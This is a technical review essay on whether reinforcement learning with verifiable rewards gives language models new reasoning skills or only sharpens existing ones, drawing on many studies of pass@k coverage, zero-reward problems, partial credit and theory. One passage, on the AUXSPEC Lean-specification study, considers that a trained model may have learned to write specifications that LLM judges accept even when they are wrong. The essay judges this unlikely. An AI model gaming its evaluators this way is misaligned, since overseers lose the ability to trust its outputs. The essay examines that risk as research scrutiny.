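A stricter test counts a problem as learned only if the trained model solves it reliably. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems about physical relations, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a familiar formula fails under certain conditions. For example, the heating effect of carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to small increases in its concentration. But for a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71. The model has to write a program that computes the answer, without being told that the familiar formula fails.

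The training experiments used 70 such relations and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, each model attempted 20 versions of a problem for each relation, with different numbers in each version. It made 64 attempts per version, or 1,280 per relation. Qwen3-8B never succeeded on 14 relations and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded on 5. Ran and colleagues then trained both models with DAPO and counted a relation as learned if accuracy on it reached 50%. Without any worked examples, the models learned 3 of the 19 relations they had never solved.

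Those three are counterexamples to a budgeted version of the hypothesis with a limit of 1,024 attempts and a threshold of one half. After 1,280 failures, the base model's average success rate on a relation is probably below 0.24%, or below about 0.6% after allowing for the search through 70 relations. Ran and colleagues had set a rule in advance that no never-solved relation would reach 50% in any run, and the Qwen3.5-9B results violated it. However, the base models made their 1,280 attempts at a temperature of 1 and could not repair faulty programs, while the trained models answered at a temperature of 0.3 and could repair code that did not run. A base model tested under the trained models' conditions might have solved one or two of these relations.

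The other 16 relations fit the sharpening hypothesis well. The base model's success rate was a good predictor of which relations it would learn. Qwen3-8B learned all 10 relations on which more than 10% of its attempts had been correct before training, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% had been. This is probably because training used groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, only about 4% of such groups contain a correct attempt, compared with 57% at a success rate of 10%. Ran and colleagues continued one run for 200 steps on eight relations that Qwen3-8B had not learned, and it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, about 8,500 attempts per relation earned no reward.

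The unlearned relations were within the model's capacity. In a randomised experiment on 17 rarely solved relations, Ran and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B up to four worked examples of each before reinforcement learning. The examples were programs the model itself had written when told the right formula. Each relation went through two training runs, with the number of examples drawn separately for each. The model learned the relation in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without. A single example raised accuracy to only 3.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.0%. Reinforcement learning could therefore amplify a few initial successes, but the model had to get the formula from outside.

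### Gains from weaker starting models

The largest gain in coverage comes from a task on which the starting model was still unreliable. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a programming problem and write a formal specification in the proof language Lean that states precisely which outputs are correct. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. On 300 held-out problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.7% to 65.7% during reinforcement learning.

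With up to 256 attempts per problem, the RL model and the supervised model it started from both solved the same 256 of the 300 problems. The RL model alone solved another 33, the supervised model alone solved 1, and neither solved the remaining 10. A split of 33 to 1 would be almost impossible if training had only reshuffled which problems the model happened to solve. The supervised model's gains were also shrinking as it made more attempts. Going from 128 to 256 attempts added only 2.7 percentage points, which left it more than 10 points behind the RL model.

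A base model that fails 256 times on a problem could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, so the count alone doesn't show how many of the 33 problems were out of its reach. The paper gives no success rates for these problems, but its totals allow a rough check on whether the RL model solved them only once each. The RL model's pass@8 was 88.2%, which is equivalent to about 265 solved problems. The problems that both models solved can account for at most 256 of these, so the 33 new ones must account for the rest, which requires an average pass@8 of at least 26%. Some of them must have become fairly easy for the RL model, though it may still have solved others only rarely.

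The choice of base model raises a bigger doubt. Supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen3.8-27B to write specifications but damaged its general reasoning, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 69.3% and may also have restored reasoning that helped with specifications, in which case some of the 33 problems required an old skill that fine-tuning had suppressed. Wang and colleagues did not draw 256 attempts from the original model. Before fine-tuning, that model solved 14.3% of the problems within four attempts, but a low score is expected from a model that has not yet learned the required format.

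The correctness checks on specifications are another possible source of error. Training and evaluation used the same kinds of check, including judgements by other language models, so the RL model may have learned to write specifications that those models accept even when they are wrong. Experts reviewed 100 of its accepted specifications and confirmed 90. On Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with expert-written ones on test cases, single-attempt accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.9% when the prompt included test cases. These results make it unlikely that the gains came mainly from exploiting the judges' errors, though they don't show that coverage at 256 attempts also grew on Verina.

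*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) makes a stronger claim based on far fewer attempts per question. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air, an instruction-tuned model, to answer questions by searching collections of documents. One test, TREC-Biogen, has 65 biomedical questions, and each report is scored by how many of the expected facts it contains. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the base model. The paper concludes that the trained model can solve in two attempts problems that the base model failed to solve in sixteen. But the average score can rise because every report includes a few more facts, even if no question goes from unsolved to solved.

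*KARL* also tracks individual questions from another search task, BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are either right or wrong. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. These questions were excluded from training, so the model could not have learned their answers directly. However, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. For example, a model that solves a question 4% of the time has a 52% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 48% chance of solving it at least once in the next 16 without any training. More attempts by the base model on the same questions would have shown how much of the 37.2% was due to luck, but the paper doesn't report any.

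### Why the counts differ

The table compares the number of newly solved problems with the number the starting model failed, because only problems it failed can be newly solved.

| Study | Starting model | Attempts before training | Newly solved, out of those failed before | Lost, out of those solved before | Is the budget large enough? | Is success after training reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
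| Wu and colleagues, ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Distilled | 1,024 to 8,192 | 48 of 841 (6%) | 175 of 2,563 (7%) | Yes | Unknown, since one hit counts |
| Wu and colleagues, DAPO on Olympiad problems | Purely pretrained | 256 | 25 of 147 (17%) | 61 of 528 (12%) | Only for success rates above about 1% | Unknown, since one hit counts |
| Ran and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | 1,280 per relation | 3 of 19 (16%) | No comparable count | Yes | Yes, at least 50% |
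| Wang and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuned | 256 | 33 of 43 (77%) | 1 of 257 (0.4%) | Only for success rates above about 1% | For some of the 33 |
| *KARL*, training questions | Instruction-tuned | 16 | 37% | None went from 16 successes to none | No | Unknown, since one hit counts |

The gap between 6% and 77% probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, while Wu and colleagues tested general reasoning models on a wide range of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit for specifications that passed only some of the checks, so their model could learn from a group of attempts in which none was fully correct.

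The kind of obstacle may matter more. Every Lean specification has to compile, whatever the problem is about. Compilation failures fell from 49.0% of attempts in the first 40 training steps to 15.5% in the last 40, which would help on almost every problem. But a model that lacks the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide gains little from getting better at other formulas. RLVR may therefore extend coverage when one general weakness blocks many problems, and do little when each problem requires a different piece of knowledge that the model lacks. This explanation fits the counts, but it was formed after they were known, and no study in the table varied the kind of obstacle while holding the model, budget and reward fixed.

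The only row with a purely pretrained starting model shows more losses than gains. The best evidence for reliable new successes comes from models that had already had other post-training, so it concerns what RLVR adds to those stages rather than to pretraining alone.

### Changing what training maximises

The lost coverage might come from the usual training objective and not from reinforcement learning as such. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so raising a problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 90% to 91%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average logarithm of the success rate, so that doubling a small rate counts as much as doubling a large one. For a problem with success rate p,

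gradient of log p = (1/p) × gradient of p = Σ (1/k) × gradient of pass@k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term of this sum, pass@1. The logarithm also includes pass@k for every larger k, so it rewards the model for keeping rare solutions available. A group of N attempts is enough to estimate roughly the first N terms, so larger groups approximate the logarithm more closely.

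In practice the method, called MaxRL, is a small change to GRPO. Both subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, but MaxRL then divides by that mean, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +7 under MaxRL and +2.65 under GRPO. If two are correct, each gets +3 under MaxRL and +1.73 under GRPO. MaxRL therefore puts more relative weight on a lone success. The paper reports that MaxRL makes repeated sampling up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO does when a perfect checker picks out the correct answer.

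MaxRL can have better coverage than GRPO without having better coverage than the base model. When every attempt at a problem fails, MaxRL's update for that group of attempts is zero, just like GRPO's, so it can't learn from the problem. If MaxRL solves a few problems that GRPO misses, a defender of sharpening can reply that it preserved or amplified rare solutions the base model already had. The result would still be evidence against the idea that RLVR must lose as much coverage as GRPO does.

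### The No Free Lunch theorem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that under certain conditions no method can avoid the loss entirely. The argument treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, and the model chooses strategy j with probability w_j. Its success rate on a problem is then

p_x = Σ w_j × q_xj, summed over the strategies

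Training changes only the weights w_j. A strategy's fitness f_j is its average success over all the problems. An idealised form of reinforcement learning multiplies each starting weight by exp(τ × f_j), where τ measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights. Strategies with high average success gain probability at the expense of the others.

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, algebra works half the time on eight and never on the other two, while geometry works half the time on those two and never on the eight. The base model uses algebra in 80% of its attempts and geometry in 20%, so its average pass@1 is 34%. If training raises the share of algebra to 98%, pass@1 rises to 39.4%, but the success rate per attempt on the two geometry problems falls from 10% to 1%. Pass@32 over all ten problems then falls from 99.3% to 85.5%, so the trained model's pass@k curve crosses below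 the base model's somewhere between k = 1 and k = 32.

The theorem assumes exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change in the weights takes probability from at least one strategy, so it lowers success on the problems only that strategy can solve. A weaker version allows other strategies a small chance of solving those problems. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at some problems, because a strategy that is nearly as good on every problem could take probability from the others with little loss of success.

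Liu also shows that a loss is unavoidable exactly when every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total. In the example, weighting each geometry problem four times as much as each algebra problem does this. Moving probability between the strategies then can't change the weighted total, so a gain on one problem always comes with a loss on another.

Liu's proof that the pass@k curves cross requires more than a loss on some problem. It also assumes "fine coverage", meaning that only strategies with below-average fitness can solve the base model's hardest problems. Training then lowers the probability of every strategy that solves them. At large k, the model has solved nearly all the easier problems at least once, so the hardest ones determine which curve is higher, and the base model must eventually move ahead. If a high-fitness strategy can also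 solve the hardest problems, the curves may not cross. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore broader than the theorem.

In this model, the mix of strategies is the same for every problem. A real language model's mix can depend on the problem, so it can learn to use geometry on geometry problems and algebra elsewhere. In the example, that would raise the success rate to 50% on all ten problems. Relatedly, Liu proves that if each problem had its own weights, idealised training would never lower success on any of them. Real models fall between these extremes because they share parameters across problems but also respond to the prompt.

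The model also assumes that training never creates a strategy or improves an existing one, so a problem that no strategy can solve before training remains unsolvable afterwards. Liu's statement that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" thus follows partly from an assumption that contradicts the new-skill hypothesis. The theorem can explain how RLVR loses coverage, but it can't show whether the 3 relations that Ran and colleagues' models learned, or the 33 problems in *AUXSPEC*, required a new skill.

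Liu claims that the theorem settles the disagreement between Yue and colleagues, whose curves crossed, and *ProRL*, which reported expansion. On this account, fine coverage held in one case and failed in the other. That is possible, but nobody has measured the strategies in either case, so the only evidence about fine coverage is whether the curves crossed. The theorem therefore describes the disagreement more precisely but does not yet resolve it.

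Liu's handling of published results shows the same weakness. In the Omni-MATH scores Liu examined, the lead of a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B over its base model fell from 14.9 points at k = 1 to −0.8 at k = 256. Without a statistical test, a deficit of 0.8 points is weak evidence that the curves cross. On MATH500 they did not cross, and Liu writes that "the price, if present, lies beyond the measured budget", which is the familiar defence of asking for a larger k. Adding a reward for diversity improved results at every measured k. Liu reconciles this apparent counterexample with a trade-off by arguing that the original run must have been making a worse trade than necessary.

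One result in the paper applies to any pair of models, whatever their strategies. It uses the share of problems with a success rate at or below p, and subtracts the share before training from the share after. The pass@k curves can't cross more often than this difference changes sign as p goes from 0 to 1. If training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty, the curves can cross at most once. Researchers can check this limit from existing results, but they need good estimates of very small success rates.

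To test whether fine coverage explains the conflict, researchers would need to take measurements before training. They could sort the base model's correct solutions to its hardest problems by method and measure how well each method works across the whole problem set. If only weak methods solve the hardest problems, and the model can't learn when to use them, Liu's account predicts a crossing. Repeating this check on several models, and recording the predictions before each RLVR run, would create a test that the theorem could fail.

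## What can training learn from when no attempt succeeds?

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group avoids this. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

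1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

which is close to G × p when p is small. With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts gives a useful group about 1.6% of the time. A problem that it solves once in 100,000 attempts gives one useful group in about 6,250. Some recipes also penalise drift from the base model, and that penalty still acts when all attempts fail, but it carries no information about the right answer.

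A trained model may still solve problems on which its base model never succeeded. The base model may have had a few successes that were too rare for the test to catch, in which case RLVR made existing successes more frequent. Rewards on easier problems may also have changed parameters that the model uses on the hard ones, or the checker may have given partial credit for wrong answers. Either of these last two explanations would better support the new-skill hypothesis than the first. If a teacher supplied solutions, we may learn little about reinforcement learning from the gain.

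### Successes that the test missed

Qu ran an experiment whose outcome probably depended on a few rare successes. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string, and the model earns a reward only if all of them are correct.

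Qu first gave three small models different supervised training. Some checkpoints learned only F, others learned F and G separately, and some were then also trained on 100 or 300 worked compositions. Each of these base models then went through the same GRPO procedure, with 150 updates and three random seeds. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on 150 held-out compositions before and after GRPO.

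| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only, then 100 compositions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 compositions | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G, no compositions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

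In the third row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 composition problems in 64 attempts at each. Two of them learned nothing from GRPO, while Gemma reached 0.476. Qu then found in Gemma's training logs that, before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts.

Those logs cover 128,000 attempts. If Gemma solved each of the six prompts exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail, so the lack of successes there is unsurprising.

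Training usually draws many more attempts than a test does, so a model that never succeeds on the test may still succeed in training. Suppose a model solves each problem of some type once in 100,000 attempts on average. A test with 9,600 attempts would have only about a 9% chance of including a success. A training run with 160,000 rollouts, a figure chosen for illustration, would have about an 80% chance. But the expected number of successes is only 1.6, and one or two rewarded attempts may change the model very little. Qu doesn't report how many training successes the two Qwen models had, so they may have had none, or too few to learn from.

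Gemma's result counts against the budgeted version of the sharpening hypothesis with a limit of 1,024 attempts and a threshold of one half. The 9,600 failures imply that at most about 16 of the 150 problems could have had a success rate above 0.29%, the upper bound for a problem that the model fails 1,024 times. After training, pass@64 was 0.500, only slightly above the single-attempt rate of 0.476. Averaged over the three runs, Gemma therefore solved about half the problems on nearly every attempt and almost never solved the others.

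The reweighting version fits the results better. A rise in the success rate from one in 21,000 to 0.476 multiplies the odds of success by about 19,000, which the formula produces when β is about 0.1. If all the problems had started at the same rate, they should all have ended near 0.476. They did not, but uneven starting rates or differences between the three runs could explain that.

The checkpoints that learned only F before seeing 300 compositions succeeded at most 1% of the time when Qu asked them to perform G by itself. Yet they sometimes used G correctly inside a composition, and GRPO raised their success rates to between 0.172 and 0.399. A researcher who listed the model's skills in advance by testing each one in isolation would therefore have recorded G as missing. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that testing separate skills predicts anything beyond what sampling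 complete solutions predicts.

GRPO also helped with problems that the starting checkpoint had probably never solved. After 100 compositions, Qwen2.5 solved 7.3% of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO raised this to 32.2%. None of these problems was in the training set. The rewards came from other strings that needed the same two operations, so rewarding a model's successes on some problems can help it solve similar ones that it has never solved.

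### Easier problems

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested whether better algorithms can replace those neighbours. The task uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches leave a central node. The model receives a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes. The base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, never produced a correct path on this version.

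They tried four methods that use no easier problems:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which tries to identify the useful steps in a response. It samples three continuations before and after each step and credits the step if more of them succeed afterwards.
- Rewarding Progress, which makes a similar comparison with continuations from another model, called a prover, and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.
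- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts and so encourages the model to vary its responses.

All four scored zero on the hard graphs. A simple programming mistake is an unlikely explanation, because all four learned a version with three branches of three nodes, on which the base model began with a success rate of about 20%.

VinePPO and Rewarding Progress failed because their step-by-step rewards still depend on complete successes. If every continuation fails both before and after a step, the estimated value of the step is zero. To avoid this, Prakash and Buvanesh gave Rewarding Progress two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half or more of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the model still learned nothing useful and often filled its responses with repeated characters. They suspect that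 the provers were too unlike the model in training, which could mean that the scores rewarded steps from which a prover could finish but the model couldn't.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failed attempts very large negative weights when the failure rate is near 1, and these updates also drove the model towards repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model kept training stable but did not produce any successes.

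Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by changing the training problems. When they mixed in an equal number of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs with plain Dr. GRPO. Two other kinds of easier graph did not work. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Mixing in all three kinds of easier graph did work, so developers may not need to identify the useful kind beforehand.

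Prakash and Buvanesh had trained one of the provers only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This is further evidence of transfer, and it means that most of the gain didn't require any reward on a hard graph. The base model solved none of the hard graphs at first, although a model that chose a branch at random and could follow it to its end would succeed once in ten attempts. The base model therefore probably couldn't follow ten connections without an error, and training on the easier graphs gave it practice at this and at backtracking.

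This is stronger evidence of new skills than a rise in pass@1, because the base model had no observed successes on the target task and the training included no worked solutions. But the base model could sometimes solve the five-by-five graphs, so a defender of sharpening can say that RLVR made its existing procedure reliable enough for longer paths, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step problem.

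### Partial credit and a sudden rise

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a type of problem it was never observed to solve before training, even without training on easier problems. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families by solution method. The problems include simulations of bouncing balls, database queries, formal proofs and competitive programming.

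The main experiment uses puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of a tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text notation for these programs, so the base model could not have seen solutions in that notation during pretraining. The underlying ideas are less novel, since computer science textbooks often explain how to recognise a pattern with a simple machine like this.

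In a family called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 others, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step. They compared three kinds of reward:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model didn't improve.
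- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With 100 steps of partial credit followed by the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence against the budgeted version with a limit of 1,024. Given the 12,800 failures, at most about eight of the 100 test problems could have had a success rate above 0.29%, and the trained model solved the whole family. However, the problems differ mainly in the colour pattern, so a model that learns one general construction can solve them all, and solving them doesn't amount to 100 separate discoveries. The comparison also sampled the base model at only one temperature.

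As in Wang and colleagues' work on Lean specifications, partial credit let the model learn before any attempt was fully correct. The tests give outside information about which wrong programs are closer to a solution, but they don't give the model a correct program. A defender of sharpening could reply that the gain depended on a richer reward than the usual 0 or 1. That reply is fair if the hypothesis concerns only all-or-nothing rewards, but its defenders should state that limit before the experiment.

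Rare successes may also help explain the long plateau. Each step used 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.01%, about one step in 13 would include a success, and 450 steps would produce about 35 successes. Those few could slowly make later successes more common.

Sun and colleagues describe the rise as grokking, a term for a model that memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because here the score on the training problems was also near zero until the rise. A rise that looks sudden may also come from steady improvement. If the success rate doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 100%, and the first half looks flat on an ordinary graph. Plotting the rate on a logarithmic scale would show whether the model was improving steadily during the plateau.

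A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same plateau and rise on HAS. Storing successful programs and reusing them in later training made the rise come earlier but slowed the improvement after it. Adding the failed test cases to the model's context also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. On a harder family called PREPEND, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution.

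Training on easier problems first could also replace partial credit. In one set of runs, Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic *Manufactoria* families, then on an intermediate one, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS when the intermediate family involved matching patterns, but its success rate stayed low when that family involved treating colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, so the model seems to have needed practice at a related procedure, which agrees with the graph study.

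### Why dense rewards worked in one study and not the other

Both studies used dense rewards, but the rewards contained different information, which probably explains much of the disagreement. DELTA uses test cases to score a failed program directly. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress estimate the value of a partial response from later successes, so they have nothing to estimate from when no attempt succeeds.

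The studies also differed in scale. Sun and colleagues trained a model with more than twice as many parameters as Prakash and Buvanesh's, taking about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 GPUs. Prakash and Buvanesh capped their runs at a day on four GPUs or 1,000 steps, although they gave VinePPO and Rewarding Progress about five times as long as the other methods. A longer run can help plain GRPO only if at least an occasional attempt succeeds.

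Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would give the graph task a reward for each valid connection in a proposed path, with everything else unchanged. The failures with strong provers and on PREPEND suggest that such a reward might not be enough. Partial credit has to lead towards complete solutions, and a model can also learn to earn it without getting closer to one.

### How far the learned programs transfer

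DELTA also tests transfer, but on a different task called BouncingSim, where the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. The base model could already solve some of the simplest problems, so these results don't show how far a skill transfers when the model started with no observed successes.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems from six families, with a reward only for fully correct programs. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. On new problems, the results depended on how far they departed from the training set:

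| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same families, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat | Near zero |

The model's success rate on the new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, was near zero before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are unusually easy to combine, because the model can join the code for two features without inventing a new method. The drop in success from basic to hard problems is difficult to attribute to any one cause, because the harder problems had faster objects, tighter containers and more collisions at once.

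### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues overcome the barrier by training the model on worked solutions. They first sample 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over, to find problems that the model solves rarely or not at all. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions, apply GRPO to a wider set of problems, and repeat the whole procedure twice.

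They tested five models, ranging from the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to instruction-tuned and distilled ones, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. They report 538 cases in total where a base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solved 226 of them.

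Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper lists 86. Without that model, the totals still imply far more newly solved cases (173) than newly unsolved ones (33). Part of the gain after training may also come from learning to work within the test settings, which probably suited one base model badly, perhaps by cutting off long answers. That model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a distilled reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems with one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

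Even if all the gains are real, the experiment can't show how much of them came from RL. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model that was given only the teacher's solutions, without RL. Their ordinary RLVR runs lacked both the teacher and the special selection of problems, so the comparison changes two things at once. The gains on the training problems are especially hard to interpret, because the model may have seen solutions to some of the problems it became able to solve. Of the 61 training problems that Qwen2.5-7B initially failed, 21 became solvable, but over the three rounds the teacher wrote solutions to 40 problems that the model was failing at the time.

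The teacher provided no solutions to the test problems, so memorised answers can't explain the gains on them. The teacher may still have taught a general way of working. Its instructions were to check the work halfway through each solution and look at an alternative method, and a few dozen examples could be enough to make a model do this more often. To separate the teacher's contribution from RL's, researchers would need four versions of each model: one trained on the teacher's solutions, one trained with RL, one trained with both and one with neither.

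Ran and colleagues came closer to this design in their experiment with physical formulas, because they measured accuracy after the worked examples and again after RL. Their result supports the claim that RL can make a rare solution reliable, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

### How many samples must a learner draw?

Theory also gives reasons to expect that weak base coverage will make learning expensive. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study the objective behind the reweighting formula. They define a coverage coefficient:

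C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

Here π* is the ideal trained model. For a single problem with a reward of 1 or 0, C is the ideal model's success rate divided by the base model's. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, the base model's success rate is one in a million and the ideal model's is 0.998, so C is about 998,000.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least proportional to

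the smaller of C and exp(R_max/β)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the ideal model, C never exceeds the exponential term, so coverage sets the limit. In the example, learning to solve the problem takes on the order of a million samples, about as many as the base model needs to solve it by luck. A larger β lowers the requirement only because it also lowers the target. With β = 0.1, C falls to about 22,000, but the ideal model then solves the problem only 2% of the time.

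The bound applies to sampling and running time, but not to the number of answers a checker must mark. Foster and colleagues describe an existing algorithm, XPO, that needs few marked answers even when the base model has poor coverage, because it selects informative responses. However, nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently in general. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few marked answers, and its running time grows polynomially with C.

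The theorem has limited implications for RLVR for two reasons. It assumes that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of the prompt and response, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. It also describes the worst case, in which the model can find the right response only by luck. Easier graphs and partly correct programs give the model other ways to find it, so the successes in those studies don't contradict the bound. The bound supports the sharpening hypothesis only for problems where the model has no such alternative.

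Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step can also reduce the computation needed. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. The model would produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, but a learner that could check each step before moving on would need only about 100 tries at individual steps.

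### Markov states

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, claim to avoid this limit. A Markov state describes the present situation with everything relevant to the next decision. In chess, it is essentially the current position, whatever moves led there. Language models usually work from everything they have written so far, so they have to learn separately that different histories can lead to the same position.

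Ten moves with two options each can produce 1,024 histories, and the number doubles with each further move. If many histories lead to the same few positions, a learner that works from positions has far fewer cases to cover. Yuan and Xie prove a performance guarantee that depends on how well training covers the positions rather than the histories. If the model receives wrong positions, the guarantee weakens by an amount that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

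They tested the idea on three grid puzzles, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Brief supervised training on each puzzle produced the base models for the comparison. They then applied GRPO, rewarding only solved puzzles. One version received the starting board and its past moves, another only the current board, and a third all past boards and moves. The puzzle program supplied the current board during training, but a separate model predicted it after each move in the tests. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, before and after GRPO.

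| Puzzle | What the model sees | Single attempt | Pass@128 | Pass@128 on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Past moves | 16.1 → 93.5 | 98 → 97 | 64 → 82 |
| Sudoku | Current board | 34.2 → 97.1 | 100 → 98 | 86 → 82 |
| Sokoban | Past moves | 0.2 → 2.3 | 22 → 4 | 1 → 0 |
| Sokoban | Current board | 0.4 → 76.1 | 28 → 81 | 3 → 37 |
| Sokoban | All boards and moves | 1.4 → 57.4 | 61 → 67 | 15 → 34 |
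| Futoshiki | Past moves | 0.0 → 0.1 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
| Futoshiki | Current board | 0.1 → 75.0 | 11 → 85 | 0 → 53 |
| Futoshiki | All boards and moves | 0.3 → 44.4 | 20 → 55 | 1 → 21 |

The clearest gain is on the harder Futoshiki puzzles. Before GRPO, the model that saw the current board solved none of them in 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved them in 42.6% of attempts. Training used only the easier puzzles, 11% of which the model could solve at least once beforehand. The learning signal therefore came from easier problems, as in the graph study, and seeing the current board seems to have made it much easier for the model to build on those successes.

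These results are compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a learner that must find a complete response to a prompt. Yuan and Xie changed the task by supplying the result of each move. Part of the ability to solve the puzzles now lies in the program or model that tracks the board, so a fair test of the sharpening hypothesis has to give the base model the same help, as in the rows for the current board.

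Yuan and Xie also required the models to output only their next move, without any written reasoning, because models that could reason often worked out the future boards for themselves. The ceiling their method exceeded may therefore result largely from that restriction. The experiment would be more relevant to ordinary RLVR if it included a model that could reason freely and had to keep track of the board on its own.

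## Do the trained skills transfer to unfamiliar problems?

If RLVR only raised the probability of particular solutions the model had already found, it would help little on problems with a different structure. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so applying it to the training problems leaves the model's answers to all other problems unchanged. But a model that has learned a procedure can apply it to problems it never trained on. Testing for transfer therefore seems to be a way to distinguish the sharpening hypothesis from the new-skill hypothesis.

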